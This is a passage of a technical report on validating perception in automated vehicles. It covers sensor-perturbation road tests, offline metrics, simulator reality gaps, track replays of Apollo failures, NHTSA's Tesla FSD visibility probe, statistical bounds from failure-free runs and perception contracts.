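2. On the car's own computers, they replayed recorded data and timed each perturbation. It had to finish before the next frame arrived, which allowed 33 milliseconds for an image and 200 for a lidar scan.
3. In the car, they altered the live sensor data while the software drove at 20 km/h. The street is 450 metres long, with three curves, no lane markings and parked cars that partly block the lane. They began with the strongest version of each perturbation and tried weaker ones only after a failure.

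The time limit excluded 5 camera and 11 lidar perturbations from the road tests. Adding fog to a camera image took 288 milliseconds and adding falling rain took 40, so the camera's road results include snow, smoke, glare and raindrops, but not fog or falling rain.

Because one of the physically based snow models took about 36 seconds per lidar scan, Lambertenghi and colleagues added faster approximations of snow, rain and fog. These keep a point at distance d with probability e^(−αd), so with α = 0.02, 67% of the points at 20 metres remain and 45% of those at 40 metres. They also add false points close to the sensor. On the recorded drive, the fast fog approximation kept 77% of the original detections on average, while the two slower fog models kept 88% and 95%. The car collided in the fast fog at every strength, but that fog may be harsher than is physically realistic.

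#### The camera-steered model

The camera system is a single network that turns an image into a steering angle, so it has no separate distance estimate to check. Of the 36 perturbations that went on to street testing, 15 caused at least one failure. The results list 36 failed runs. In 12, the steering swung so violently at the start that the test could not proceed. The car turned too sharply in another 12, did not turn sharply enough in 5, and hit something in 7.

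The size of the steering change on recorded images was a poor guide to some of these outcomes:

| Perturbation | Average squared change in steering, recorded images | Result on the street |
|---|---|---|
| Raindrops | 0.80 | Completed at full strength |
| Edge outlines drawn on the image | 0.65 | Completed at full strength |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | Turned too sharply at the three highest strengths |
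| Glass blur | 0.23 | Turned too sharply at the three highest strengths |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | Collision at full strength, after 96% of the route |

Overall, the squared change had a moderate rank correlation of 0.56 with failure, and the four perturbations with the largest average changes all caused failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues also report that the five worst combinations of perturbation and strength offline had no overlap with the five worst on the street. This is weak evidence of a mismatch because they made 119 runs in the car, about one per combination, so each combination's failure rate was in effect either 0 or 1. Dozens of combinations tied for worst, and any choice of five among them is arbitrary.

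#### The lidar pipeline

The lidar system has separate perception, planning and control, but its perception is a geometric procedure rather than a trained network. The procedure removes the ground and groups the remaining points into objects. Of the 20 perturbations that reached the street, 16 caused a failure, and 6 of those did so at every strength. Of the 36 failed runs, 30 were collisions.

The offline measure here was retention, the share of the original detections that remain after the perturbation. Loss of retention had a correlation of 0.40 with failure. Randomly removing points lowered retention to 64.7% in the worst case, yet the car completed the route even at the perturbation's full strength. Removing whole laser beams lowered retention to 64.6%, and the car collided at two of three strengths. Adding uniform noise only to the points that belong to other vehicles never lowered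 retention below 94%, but the car collided at every strength.

Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that vehicles vanished from the detections in the live runs and reappeared a few frames later. They suspect that this flicker kept the planner from settling on a path. That would explain how a car can crash when most detections remain, but they did not measure the flicker. Their figure for detections within 5 metres, at least 94%, cannot test the explanation because it covers only the runs without a failure.

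The two systems differ in their whole design and drove different parts of the street on different days, so the two sets of results do not show that lidar is more fragile than a camera.

#### What one street can show

The failures clustered at particular places. Several of the camera's clusters were in the middle of the route, and most lidar collisions happened early on. This fits the lane example, in which whether an error is harmless depends on where the car is. Another street could therefore produce a different list of dangerous perturbations. The camera network had also been trained on this street. With about one run per combination, some results may be due to chance. The perturbations alter only the sensor data, so they don't include physical effects such as a slippery road.

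Like the 2021 study by Ul Haq and colleagues, the Passat tests showed that a car can fail after small offline errors. Large errors almost always meant failure in the 2021 study, but the Passat drove without trouble despite large errors with raindrops and edge outlines. No one has tested the three-second comparison by Stocco and colleagues on a full-size car.

### Training on altered images and driving in real weather

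Lambertenghi and colleagues also used the perturbations for training. They added one altered copy of each image to the camera network's training set, with a random perturbation and strength, and then drove the original and the retrained network over the full route in real conditions. Each network had three runs per condition:

| Condition | Original network, completed runs | Retrained network, completed runs |
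|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the four difficult conditions, the retrained network completed 12 of 12 runs and the original completed 1 of 12, a difference far too large to be luck. The retrained network also stayed slightly closer to the reference path in normal conditions. The study has no comparison with a network trained for longer on unaltered images, so some of the gain could come from the extra training. It also tested only one network of each kind, on the street used to train both.

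The last row counts against using the perturbations as tests. The original network had completed its route with artificial raindrops at full strength, but it failed all three times with real ones. The earlier route was shorter, which may be part of the reason. Even so, an engineer relying on the artificial raindrops would have expected no trouble in the rain. Altered images can evidently make a network more robust without being accurate enough to predict where it will fail.

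### The case for testing the component

Offline tests have practical advantages over online tests. They can run every version of a network on exactly the same images, whereas no two drives down a street are the same. They can also include perturbations that take half a minute per frame to apply, and they put nobody at risk. The Passat study covered all 72 perturbations offline but only 56 on the road.

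The best evidence that such offline tests can also be informative is *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023). Schreier, Renz and colleagues trained 16 lidar detectors and tested each in the same simulated car, with the same planner, on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres. Detectors with higher average precision, the standard accuracy score, had fewer collisions, with a correlation of 0.90 in magnitude. Computing the offline scores took about four minutes per detector, and the driving took three days.

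This relation is much closer than the one on the street, and the system is more like those covered in this report, since it has a trained perception component and a separate planner. But Schreier and colleagues asked an easier question. They compared detectors by their averages over many routes, which largely evened out the chance differences in timing that decide a single run. Half of the detectors had only half the training time, which widened the differences between them. The offline scores also came from recordings of each detector's own drives, so they already included the views that its mistakes had led to. The study supports using offline scores to choose between detectors, but it did not test whether those scores can identify the weather in which a given detector will cause a crash.

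### Measures that do better than average error

Several of these studies tried more than one offline measure on the same drives:

| Study | Ordinary measure | Correlation with driving result | Alternative | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codevilla and colleagues, steering | Mean squared error | 0.39 | Mean absolute error | 0.61 |
| | | | Share of images with a large error relative to the correct angle | 0.64 |
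| Schreier and colleagues, detectors | Average precision | 0.90 | The same, with more weight on nearby objects | 0.96 |
| | | | Change in the planned path | 0.77 |
| Lambertenghi and colleagues, camera | Mean squared change | 0.56 | Largest single change | 0.55 |
| Lambertenghi and colleagues, lidar | Lost detections | 0.40 | Error in object position | 0.19 |

Giving nearby objects more weight makes sense because a car has less time to recover from missing them. But with only 16 detectors, the increase from 0.90 to 0.96 is small.

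Scoring perception errors by the change in the planned path has the apparent advantage of ignoring errors that do not affect the plan. The tester runs the planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measures how far apart the two paths are. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) proposed a measure of this kind and found that people's judgements agreed with it more often than with standard scores. In the driving tests by Schreier and colleagues, however, path change did worse than plain average precision. The score also depends on the planner, and *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that such scores are comparable only when they come from the same planner.

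*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) finds a similar gap for planners. Across eight driving methods, the average distance between the planned path and a recorded one was not significantly related to closed-loop results, while a composite score for safety and progress had a correlation of 0.90 with them. That score rates the planned path, so it cannot be used to evaluate a detector without a planner.

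Persistence ought to matter most, going by the lane example, but the evidence for measuring it is thin. Codevilla and colleagues tried adding up the steering error over successive frames, and to their surprise this did not improve the correlation. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, take a more physical approach. For an object that the detector misses, they calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it. If the object moves at constant speed, the distance is R, the closing speed is v and the reaction time is t, this is

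braking needed = v² / (2(R − vt))

At a closing speed of 10 m/s and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, an object 30 metres away requires braking at 1.9 m/s², and one 15 metres away requires 4.2 m/s². The score for a missed object is the highest braking required during the miss, so a miss that continues as the car approaches gets a worse score. The score for a detected object that isn't there is the average braking multiplied by the duration. One such false detection required only gentle braking at any moment, but it lasted 19 seconds and added up to a speed loss of 7.2 m/s.

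By these measures, 65% to 93% of the errors in two large sets of recorded drives were below the level that Kaul and colleagues consider critical. Many of the remaining errors were wrongly rated critical because the method ignores lanes. In one of the sets, about 90% of the missed cars rated critical were outside the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find errors that merit closer inspection, and nobody has yet checked the scores against closed-loop crashes.

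Precision weighted towards nearby objects is the best-supported measure for comparing detectors. For steering networks, it helps to use absolute or thresholded errors and to include images from positions off the ideal path. No measure has yet proved reliable for predicting which weather will make a particular vehicle fail. Testers can still use offline scores to decide which conditions to simulate first, provided they also simulate a random sample of the conditions that scored well, to estimate how many failures the scores missed.

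## Whether simulated failures occur on real vehicles

A counterexample comes from a simulated vehicle, and a real one may behave differently in the same conditions. In the Passat tests, the car completed its route with artificial raindrops at full strength but failed every time with real raindrops. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review from October 2026, distinguishes two kinds of disagreement. A false alarm is a failure that occurs only in simulation, so engineers spend time on a defect the real vehicle doesn't have. In a missed failure, the simulated vehicle passes but the real one would fail, giving engineers false confidence.

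### How simulators produce false alarms and missed failures

Most errors in a simulator can cause either problem, depending on their direction:

| Error in the simulator | False alarm | Missed failure |
|---|---|---|
| Image appearance | A network trained on photographs overlooks a rendered pedestrian | A network trained on rendered images does well on them but badly on real ones |
| Sensor physics | Simulated fog removes more lidar points than real fog would | Simulated fog leaves the lidar untouched, as in CARLA 0.9.11 |
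| Vehicle dynamics | Simulated brakes are weaker than the real ones | The simulated road stays dry in the rain |
| Combination of conditions | Heavy rain falls from a clear sky | A rule against such scenes also excludes real sunshowers |

Suppose the braking car travels at 20 m/s and detects the obstacle at 27 metres. If its real brakes decelerate it at 8 m/s², it stops 2 metres short of the obstacle. A simulator set to 7 m/s² gives a score of −1.6, a false alarm. If the simulator is set to 8 m/s² but the real brakes reach only 7 m/s², the simulation misses a real crash.

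Searching makes false alarms more likely, because a sampler that moves towards low scores also moves towards any simulator flaw that lowers them. If a renderer draws wet roads badly when the sun is low, and the network misreads them, cross-entropy sampling will concentrate its runs on those conditions just as it would for a real weakness. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving at nine companies. One, an engineering manager, said that critical scenarios generated by optimisation or AI can become unrealistic.

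Engineers can identify a false alarm by repeating the counterexample with a real car. Missed failures are harder to find because they are not among the counterexamples, so engineers also have to test the real car in conditions that the simulated car handled well.

### Repeating simulated cases on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tried both kinds of case on a real car. The car had to turn right at a junction while a pedestrian walked into the road, hesitated and then walked on. For the simulation, the team used a detailed digital copy of a California test site, built from camera and lidar recordings. The simulated car ran Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving system, which uses neural networks to find obstacles in lidar data.

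The search varied how long the pedestrian waited before starting to walk (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walked before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and how long they hesitated (1 to 3 seconds). It did not vary light or weather.

The requirement was that the car's centre always stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's centre. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so a violation can mean either a collision or that the pedestrian passed safely beside the car. Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% violated the requirement.

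The team plotted the results and chose seven cases for the track. Two had failed in simulation. Three were marginal, meaning they had passed but had settings similar to those of failed cases. The last two were robustly safe, meaning all cases with similar settings had also passed. The team left out simulated failures with long starting delays because the track equipment could not easily reproduce those delays.

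On the track, a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road in front of a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo. These are the smallest distances in metres, with violations in bold:

| Case | Simulation | Track runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | **2.23** | **2.06** (collision), **2.24**, 4.02, 6.19 |
| Unsafe 2 | **1.91** | **1.58**, **2.24**, **2.44**, 3.24 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 |
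| Marginal 2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 | **1.94**, 5.73, 6.36 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 |

The car violated the requirement in 5 of the 8 runs of unsafe cases (62.5%) and met it in 14 of the 15 other runs (93.3%). If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven less than 1% of the time, so the simulation helped to predict the track results. The other three runs of unsafe cases were false alarms, and one run of the third marginal case was a missed failure.

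Of the 15 track runs of cases that were safe in simulation, one ended in failure. Because 98% of the simulated cases were safe, a failure rate of one in 15 among them would mean about 85 hidden failures, compared with about 16 real ones among the cases that failed in simulation. The true number of hidden failures is probably much lower, because ten of the 15 runs were of marginal cases, which the team chose for being close to failures. None of the five runs of robustly safe cases failed, but five runs are too few to show that such cases rarely fail on the track. Even with a failure rate of 30%, all five would go well about one time in six.

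Fremont and colleagues list several possible reasons for the disagreements:

- The real car may have started from a slightly different position because of GPS error.
- A person started the dummy by hand when a timer ran out, so its timing was imprecise.
- The simulated lidar produced fewer points than the real one, and the simulated camera images were synthetic.
- Apollo ran on different computers in the car and in the simulation, which affected its timing.

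To reduce the effect of the imprecise timing, Fremont and colleagues measured how the dummy actually moved in four track runs and simulated each run five times. At the worst point, the real and simulated paths of the car still differed by 5 to 11 on a scale that treats a metre and a second as equal. Repeated simulations of the same run differed by only about 1 to 4. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not fully model the slight uphill slope. The researchers conclude that the simulation isn't accurate enough to give guarantees about the real car.

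They also replayed the track recordings to look for causes of the six violations. In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the remaining four, it kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. They diagnosed only the track runs, so the simulated car may have failed for different reasons. Most of the violations came from planning, so the agreement rates are also weak evidence about searches over fog or sunlight, whose results depend on how accurately the simulator reproduces sensor data.

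Comparing simulated failures with track tests takes a lot of work. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs. A track team can program a dummy to hesitate for 2.67 seconds, but it cannot control the density of fog or the position of the sun.

### How well researchers have tested light and weather

The review covers 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the differences between simulated and real driving tests. Of these, 105 concern perception, including 56 on cameras alone, 23 on lidar alone and 10 on radar alone. Only three of the 235 used a chamber that produces artificial rain, fog or spray, where a team would be able to test a real sensor repeatedly in the same weather.

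The review sorts the measurements in its 235 studies into four groups: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Researchers compared sensor data or detections in 107 studies, but reported safety outcomes such as collisions in only 34. Only 61 studies used measurements from more than one group, and three used all four.

These counts matter because a difference in the images, like a perception error, may not change a test's result. But *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* points out that a small timing error can reverse the result when the car brakes just in time. The reviewers could not determine from their data how many studies had traced a difference to the test result. They also warn that recordings alone cannot support claims about closed-loop driving. They recommend running matched tests in simulation and reality and reporting all four combinations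 of pass and fail, as one can do with the Apollo results.

Song and colleagues interviewed practitioners who described similar limits. Two said that lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour, among other effects, are costly or difficult to simulate faithfully. Others mentioned materials and reflections, which remain difficult even for 3D Gaussian splatting. They said that whether a simulator is good enough depends on the purpose of the test, so one that suits tests of planning or control may be unsuitable for perception. A chief engineer added that even assessing how realistic a simulated image or lidar scan is can be hard.

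Another engineer described a mismatch that better graphics would not fix. Developers often have to compress a network before it can run on the car's computer, and the compressed version may behave differently. A search that uses the original network would then be testing a different network from the one in the car.

Seven of the nine practitioners came from the researchers' own contacts, and the practitioners' accounts describe experiences rather than measurements. These accounts are still relevant to the TaxiNet study, in which shadows caused failures on clear afternoons. X-Plane rendered those shadows, so whether a real aircraft would fail at the same hours depends on how closely the simulated shadows match real ones in position, darkness and edges.

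### What learned renderers add and lack

Renderers built from recordings of real streets should reduce the differences in appearance. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns a recorded drive into a three-dimensional scene and produces both camera images and lidar scans from it. Because both sensors use the same geometry, a wall is at the same distance in the image and in the scan. A second network repairs camera images rendered from positions the recording car never occupied.

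They tested the result on existing driving models, including two called UniAD and VAD, by measuring how well each model detected objects. The scores are average precision, where higher is better:

| Images | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.380 | 0.202 |
| AETHER, on the recorded path | 0.265 | 0.170 |
| AETHER, 3 metres to the side | 0.242 | 0.149 |
| OmniRe, on the recorded path | 0.263 | 0.107 |

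AETHER builds on the reconstruction method OmniRe and adds a repair network. The repair lowered FID, a standard measure of how far a set of generated images is from real ones, from 47.2 to 16.9. VAD's detection improved by more than half, but UniAD's hardly changed. A renderer's FID is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a particular network will perform on its images.

Poor images can also change how a car drives. In closed-loop tests, VAD completed 42% of its route with the repaired images and 10% with the unrepaired ones. An engineer who used the unrepaired images would have blamed VAD for many failures that the renderer caused.

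To help separate the two, Li and colleagues mark each step of a run as trusted or not. A step is trusted if the car's heading is within 10 degrees of the recorded one and the car is close enough to the recorded path for the driving model to keep at least 90% of its detection score on that path. For UniAD, that means within 3 metres of the path. With traffic that reacted to the car, 64% of the collisions that were the car's fault happened in trusted steps.

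This test compares rendered images only with other rendered images. UniAD's detection score is 30% lower on AETHER's images than on real photographs of the same path. Li and colleagues report this drop separately, but the mark does not account for it, so a collision in a trusted step can still be a false alarm.

Simulated traffic also caused false alarms, independently of the images. When the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, 195 of 656 test runs ended in a collision that was not the tested car's fault, nearly always because another vehicle hit it from behind. When those vehicles could brake for the car, the number of such collisions fell to nine. Whether this reactive traffic resembles real driving is untested.

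For a search over environmental conditions, AETHER's main limitation is that it does not yet model weather.

Video world models can generate new lighting and weather because they learn from large collections of recordings to produce whole scenes. *Controllable Surround-View Video World Model for Long-Horizon Autonomous Driving* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents BoschDreams, a model from Bosch. A conventional 3D simulator moves the vehicles and pedestrians and draws the road layout and a box around each object in each camera's view. The network turns these outlines into realistic video from seven cameras, guided by a caption and, optionally, a real starting image. It produces more than ten images per second for each camera, which is fast enough for closed-loop tests at the cameras' normal rate.

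| | AETHER | BoschDreams | Waymo's world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Camera and lidar | Seven cameras | Camera and lidar |
| Weather | Not yet modelled | Drawn by the network, guided by a caption | Set through written prompts |
| Source of object positions | The reconstructed scene | A 3D simulator | The layout given to the model |

The simulator in BoschDreams provides the ground truth for each run, and the images have to match that ground truth. Jiang and colleagues report an average error in the car's trajectory of 4.9 metres at high quality and 7.0 metres at real-time speed. Video that shows the car that far from its simulated position could easily reverse the result of a run like the one in fog, which the braking car failed by 3 metres.

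Competing models also commonly use text to control the weather. Jiang and colleagues compare BoschDreams with ten others, including GAIA-2, NVIDIA's OmniDreams and Cosmos-Transfer 2.5, and all of them accept text. Their other inputs include road layouts, the car's path, camera positions and images, but the comparison lists no numerical weather setting for any of them. A search cannot adjust captions gradually, just as it cannot with Waymo's prompts. A caption such as "dense fog" also gives no visibility distance, so an engineer who found a failure would not know which real fog to test or to exclude from the design domain.

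A conventional simulator therefore still has an advantage in a search over weather because its settings are numerical, although its images are less realistic. An engineer could use it to find a failure and then describe the same scene to a world model. If the network also fails on the more realistic images, the simulator's image appearance is less likely to have caused the original failure. If the network does not fail, the result is harder to interpret, because the world model may have drawn thinner fog than the simulator did.

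### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

Crashes on public roads also provide evidence about reduced visibility. In October 2024, NHTSA, the US road safety agency, opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), after receiving reports of four crashes with the software engaged in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. FSD uses only cameras to observe the road, and a human driver has to supervise it.

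By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes in reduced visibility involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) raises the concern that FSD fails to notice when poor visibility degrades its cameras, or fails to warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect the conditions or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

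The alleged defect therefore concerns the warning as well as the driving. NHTSA has not stated why the software missed those vehicles, and it has not concluded that a defect exists. According to Tesla's analysis, an update to the system that detects poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla has said that a newer method, "direct photon counting", eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. As of March 2026, the agency did not know when Tesla had introduced this method or which cars had it.

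Nine crashes are too few to estimate a failure rate, especially without data on the distance driven in poor visibility. The agency also believes that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The crashes do not confirm any of the simulated failures described earlier, which involved other systems. However, a falsification tool could search for violations of a requirement based on these crashes, such as "whenever visibility is too poor for the cameras, an alert follows within two seconds". None of the searches described so far included a driver who needs time to react.

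In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) how far away the system can detect and classify objects, and how accurately it measures relative speed, in clear and well-lit conditions and in fog, smoke and glare. For conditions that vary in severity, NHTSA also asked for the corresponding figures, such as visibility range or fog density. Detection distance in fog determined whether the car crashed in the braking example, so engineers could use such measurements to check a simulator directly. If simulated fog shortened the detection distance much more than real fog did, the simulator's counterexamples would probably include false alarms.

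NHTSA also asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, how soon it then alerts the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026.

*NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) reports that the investigation is now an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million vehicles, a step required before NHTSA can seek a recall. The investigation appeared to be still open in early December 2026, with no recall announced.

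## What a search without failures shows, and how perception error can be bounded

Thousands of simulated runs in glare and fog without a crash are evidence of safety but not proof, because fog density, sun angle and starting distance vary continuously and a search tries only a finite number of combinations. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) gives an example of a failure that is easy to miss. From certain starting positions, a simulated aircraft steered by a version of TaxiNet left the runway because the network mistook a marking at the side for the centreline. Random search needed 145 runs on average to find this failure once. At that rate, a search of 100 runs has a 50% chance of missing it.

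### No failures in 4,000 random runs

Suppose that every run has the same probability p of failing and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in N runs is then (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^4000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/4000 = 0.075%

If the true failure rate were higher than 0.075%, fewer than one in twenty searches of 4,000 runs would finish without a failure. This limit is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so 400 runs without a failure give a limit of 0.75%.

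A rate of 0.075% is one failure in about 1,300 runs. With 30-second runs like TaxiNet's, that could still mean one failure in every 11 hours of taxiing. Lowering the limit to one in a million runs would take three million runs without a failure, or almost three years of simulated time.

The limit also applies only to the mix of conditions that the sampler drew. Suppose a car always crashes in dense fog, and each simulated run has a 0.05% chance of dense fog. There is a 13.5% chance that 4,000 runs include no dense fog. On a coast where 5% of trips are in such fog, the car would crash on 5% of trips, about 67 times the limit.

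The limit is also misleading if engineers keep changing the system until it passes. Suppose they test 14 versions, each with a true failure rate of 0.075%. Each has a 5% chance of completing 4,000 runs without a failure, so the chance that at least one does is about 51%.

### Why the calculation fails for an adaptive search

An adaptive sampler breaks the assumption that every run has the same chance of failing, because it uses earlier scores to choose the next condition. Suppose that 1% of the original conditions cause a failure, all of them in the early morning, and that the scores of safe runs don't indicate where these failures are. If the first 100 random runs score lower in the evening, and the sampler then draws the dangerous mornings only a hundredth as often, the chance of failure per run falls from 1% to 0.01%.

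| Search | Chance of finding no failure in 4,000 runs |
|---|---|
| All runs random | 0.99^4000, practically zero |
| 100 random runs, then 3,900 adapted ones | 0.99^100 × 0.9999^3900, about 25% |

In the second case, an engineer who applied the formula would report a failure rate below 0.075% when the true rate is 1%. The importance weights described earlier do not solve this, because they multiply observed failures and there are none. A simple remedy is to add a separate set of random runs. If 1,000 of these produce no failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%, whatever the adaptive search did.

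Halton points are not random draws either, so the formula does not strictly apply to them.

### The two conditions of a perception contract

More runs can lower the limit but never bring it to zero. A perception contract approaches the problem from the other side, by asking how wrong the network may be before the vehicle becomes unsafe. For each true state x, the contract M gives a set M(x) of allowed outputs. Miao and colleagues define it by two conditions, where R is a set of safe states that the vehicle should never leave:

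- **Conformance:** for every state x in R and every environment e in the chosen range, the network's output h(x, e) is in M(x).
- **Correctness:** for every state x in R and every output y in M(x), the next state f(x, g(y)) is also in R.

If correctness and conformance both hold, a vehicle that starts in R stays there, because at each step the network gives an allowed output, which keeps the next state in R. Engineers can check correctness without rendering images, since it does not involve the weather, and conformance does not involve the brakes or the controller. Enlarging M(x) makes conformance easier to achieve and correctness harder.

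### The largest safe error for a braking car

The braking car from the earlier sections shows how to find such a set. As before, its controller brakes fully when the reported distance is at most the stopping distance plus 15 metres (40 metres at 20 m/s). Let the margin m be the true distance minus the stopping distance:

m = d − v²/16

The value of m stays constant while the car brakes fully, because both terms shrink by the same amount. When the car does not brake, m falls by the distance the car travels, which is 2 metres per frame at 20 m/s and ten frames per second. The car can still stop in time as long as m is above zero, so R is the set of states with m > 0.

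Suppose that the network never overestimates the distance by more than E metres. If m is above 2 metres, the car can go one more frame without braking and m will still be positive. If m is 2 metres or less, the car has to brake now. The reported distance then exceeds the stopping distance by at most 2 + E metres, and the controller brakes if this excess is no more than 15 metres. The largest safe overestimate is therefore 13 metres.

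With an error of 14 metres, the network could output 41 metres when the true distance is 27. The car would continue for another frame, start braking at 25 metres and touch the obstacle. At 10 m/s, the car covers only 1 metre per frame, so the largest safe error at that speed is 14 metres. A contract can therefore allow different errors in different states.

Unlike the simulations with perfect and always-wrong perception, this proof covers errors that change in any way from frame to frame.

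The contract can be looser still, because the network's output in a given frame makes no difference to safety while m is above 2 metres. The network may even miss the obstacle in such a frame. At 20 m/s, its error has to stay within 13 metres only once the obstacle is 27 metres away or closer. In the fog of the first example, the network detected nothing until the obstacle was 22 metres away, which violates even this contract.

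The contract does not limit how much the network can underestimate the distance to an obstacle. A network that always reported an obstacle one metre ahead would satisfy the contract, and the car would stop wherever it was. Requiring the car to make progress as well would limit underestimates.

### Proving correctness and sampling conformance

The calculation for the braking car proves correctness, given the model of the car. Nobody can prove conformance this way for a real camera, because that would require a formula for every image in every kind of weather. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) therefore proves correctness but uses sampling to check conformance.

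Their main example is a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. A network finds known points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and angles. From 2.3 kilometres out, the aircraft has to stay inside a series of shrinking boxes. Two parameters describe the light: the ambient brightness and the angle of the sun to the runway. The algorithm works in rounds:

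1. It samples aircraft states and light conditions, runs the perception system on them, and fits a contract that contains a chosen share of the estimates.
2. It computes a set that contains every state the aircraft could reach if perception gave any output the contract allows.
3. If part of this set lies outside the boxes, it splits the starting positions into smaller groups, removes the light conditions with the worst estimates, and starts a new round.

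The algorithm stops when all reachable states are inside the boxes, or when some group of starting positions is certain to fail. For one set of starting positions, it needed 12 rounds. The remaining light conditions are an estimate of the system's tolerance.

The accepted conditions exclude sun angles between about 14 and 23 degrees at nearly normal brightness, where glare washed out the runway and made the system unreliable. At the same angles in dimmer surroundings, the system worked well because the sun made up for the missing light. In eight of ten random landings outside the accepted conditions, the aircraft left the boxes. Falsification could have found those eight failures, but not the region in which the aircraft is safe if perception conforms.

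The guarantee inside that region depends on the sampling. Li and colleagues wanted at least 90% of estimates to fall inside the contract. For n random samples, they use the rule

true conformance ≥ measured conformance − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

which holds with probability 1 − δ. To keep the gap to one percentage point with δ = 0.1%, they need about 34,500 samples. They took 40,000 and measured 92.4%.

That leaves a large gap in the proof, which assumes that every estimate in a landing conforms. A simulated landing contains about 1,000 estimates, and in 30 test landings 98.6% of them conformed, so an average of 14 per landing did not. All 30 landings were still safe, and only one left the computed set of reachable states. The system can evidently tolerate some errors that the proof does not cover, but the evidence for this comes from the test landings. Thirty landings without a failure put the failure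 rate below about 10%.

Even with an average of 92.4%, nearly every estimate could be wrong within a small range of light conditions, so it helps that Li and colleagues also mapped conformance across those conditions.

An engineer could instead require 99.995% conformance for each estimate, which would give at least 95% for all 1,000 together. But the allowed sets would then have to be much larger, which might make the proof of correctness fail. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) similarly warns that naively combining error bounds from data with symbolic proofs is needlessly cautious and scales poorly, especially for data collected over time.

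### Correcting perception while the car drives

A moving car has no access to its true state x, so it cannot look up M(x). Miao and colleagues therefore use the contract in reverse. Given the network's output y, they find the true states that could have produced it and pass the riskiest one to the controller. If fog can make the network overestimate distance by up to 20 metres, an output of 50 metres could mean a true distance of 30, so the controller acts as if the distance were 30. When the output is accurate, the car therefore brakes 20 metres early.

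A Bayesian neural network learned the set of possible states from about 5,000 pairs of true states and the perception network's outputs, collected in CARLA in 20 kinds of weather. Its weights are random, so repeated queries with the same perception output give a spread of possible states.

The test used an adaptive cruise control system that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car in front. It covered 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the real networks. The correction kept those nine safe and made 33 of the 45 unsafe ones safe, or 73%. Miao and colleagues chose five extreme kinds of bad weather, so 45 failures in 54 scenarios is not a typical rate.

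In the 12 scenarios that the correction did not recover, the logs contained moments when the true state was outside the predicted set, so conformance had failed. On separate test data, the true state was inside the set 91.2% of the time. The results also depended strongly on the steering controller:

| Steering controller | Unsafe scenarios recovered |
|---|---|
| Simplified kinematic | 15 of 15 |
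| Stanley | 12 of 15 |
| Pure pursuit | 6 of 15 |

The roads, weather and networks were the same for all three. A likely explanation is that the controllers steered the car into different positions, and the learned set was less accurate in some of them.

Trips with the correction took 2.8% longer on average than trips with perfect perception. This is a small increase, although a few seconds of harsh braking or abrupt steering would not show up in trip time.

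The method also assumes that any command that is safe in a riskier state is safe in a less risky one. This is reasonable for the distance to the car in front, since braking for a close car is also safe for a distant one. It is doubtful for steering, because a car at the left edge of its lane and a car at the right edge are equally close to danger but need opposite commands.

For the taxiing aircraft, Chakraborty and colleagues instead trained a classifier on known failures to recognise when the whole system is about to fail. A more cautious fallback controller then takes over. This leaves normal operation unchanged, but it relies on the classifier recognising the danger in time.

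### Designing the controller around the error

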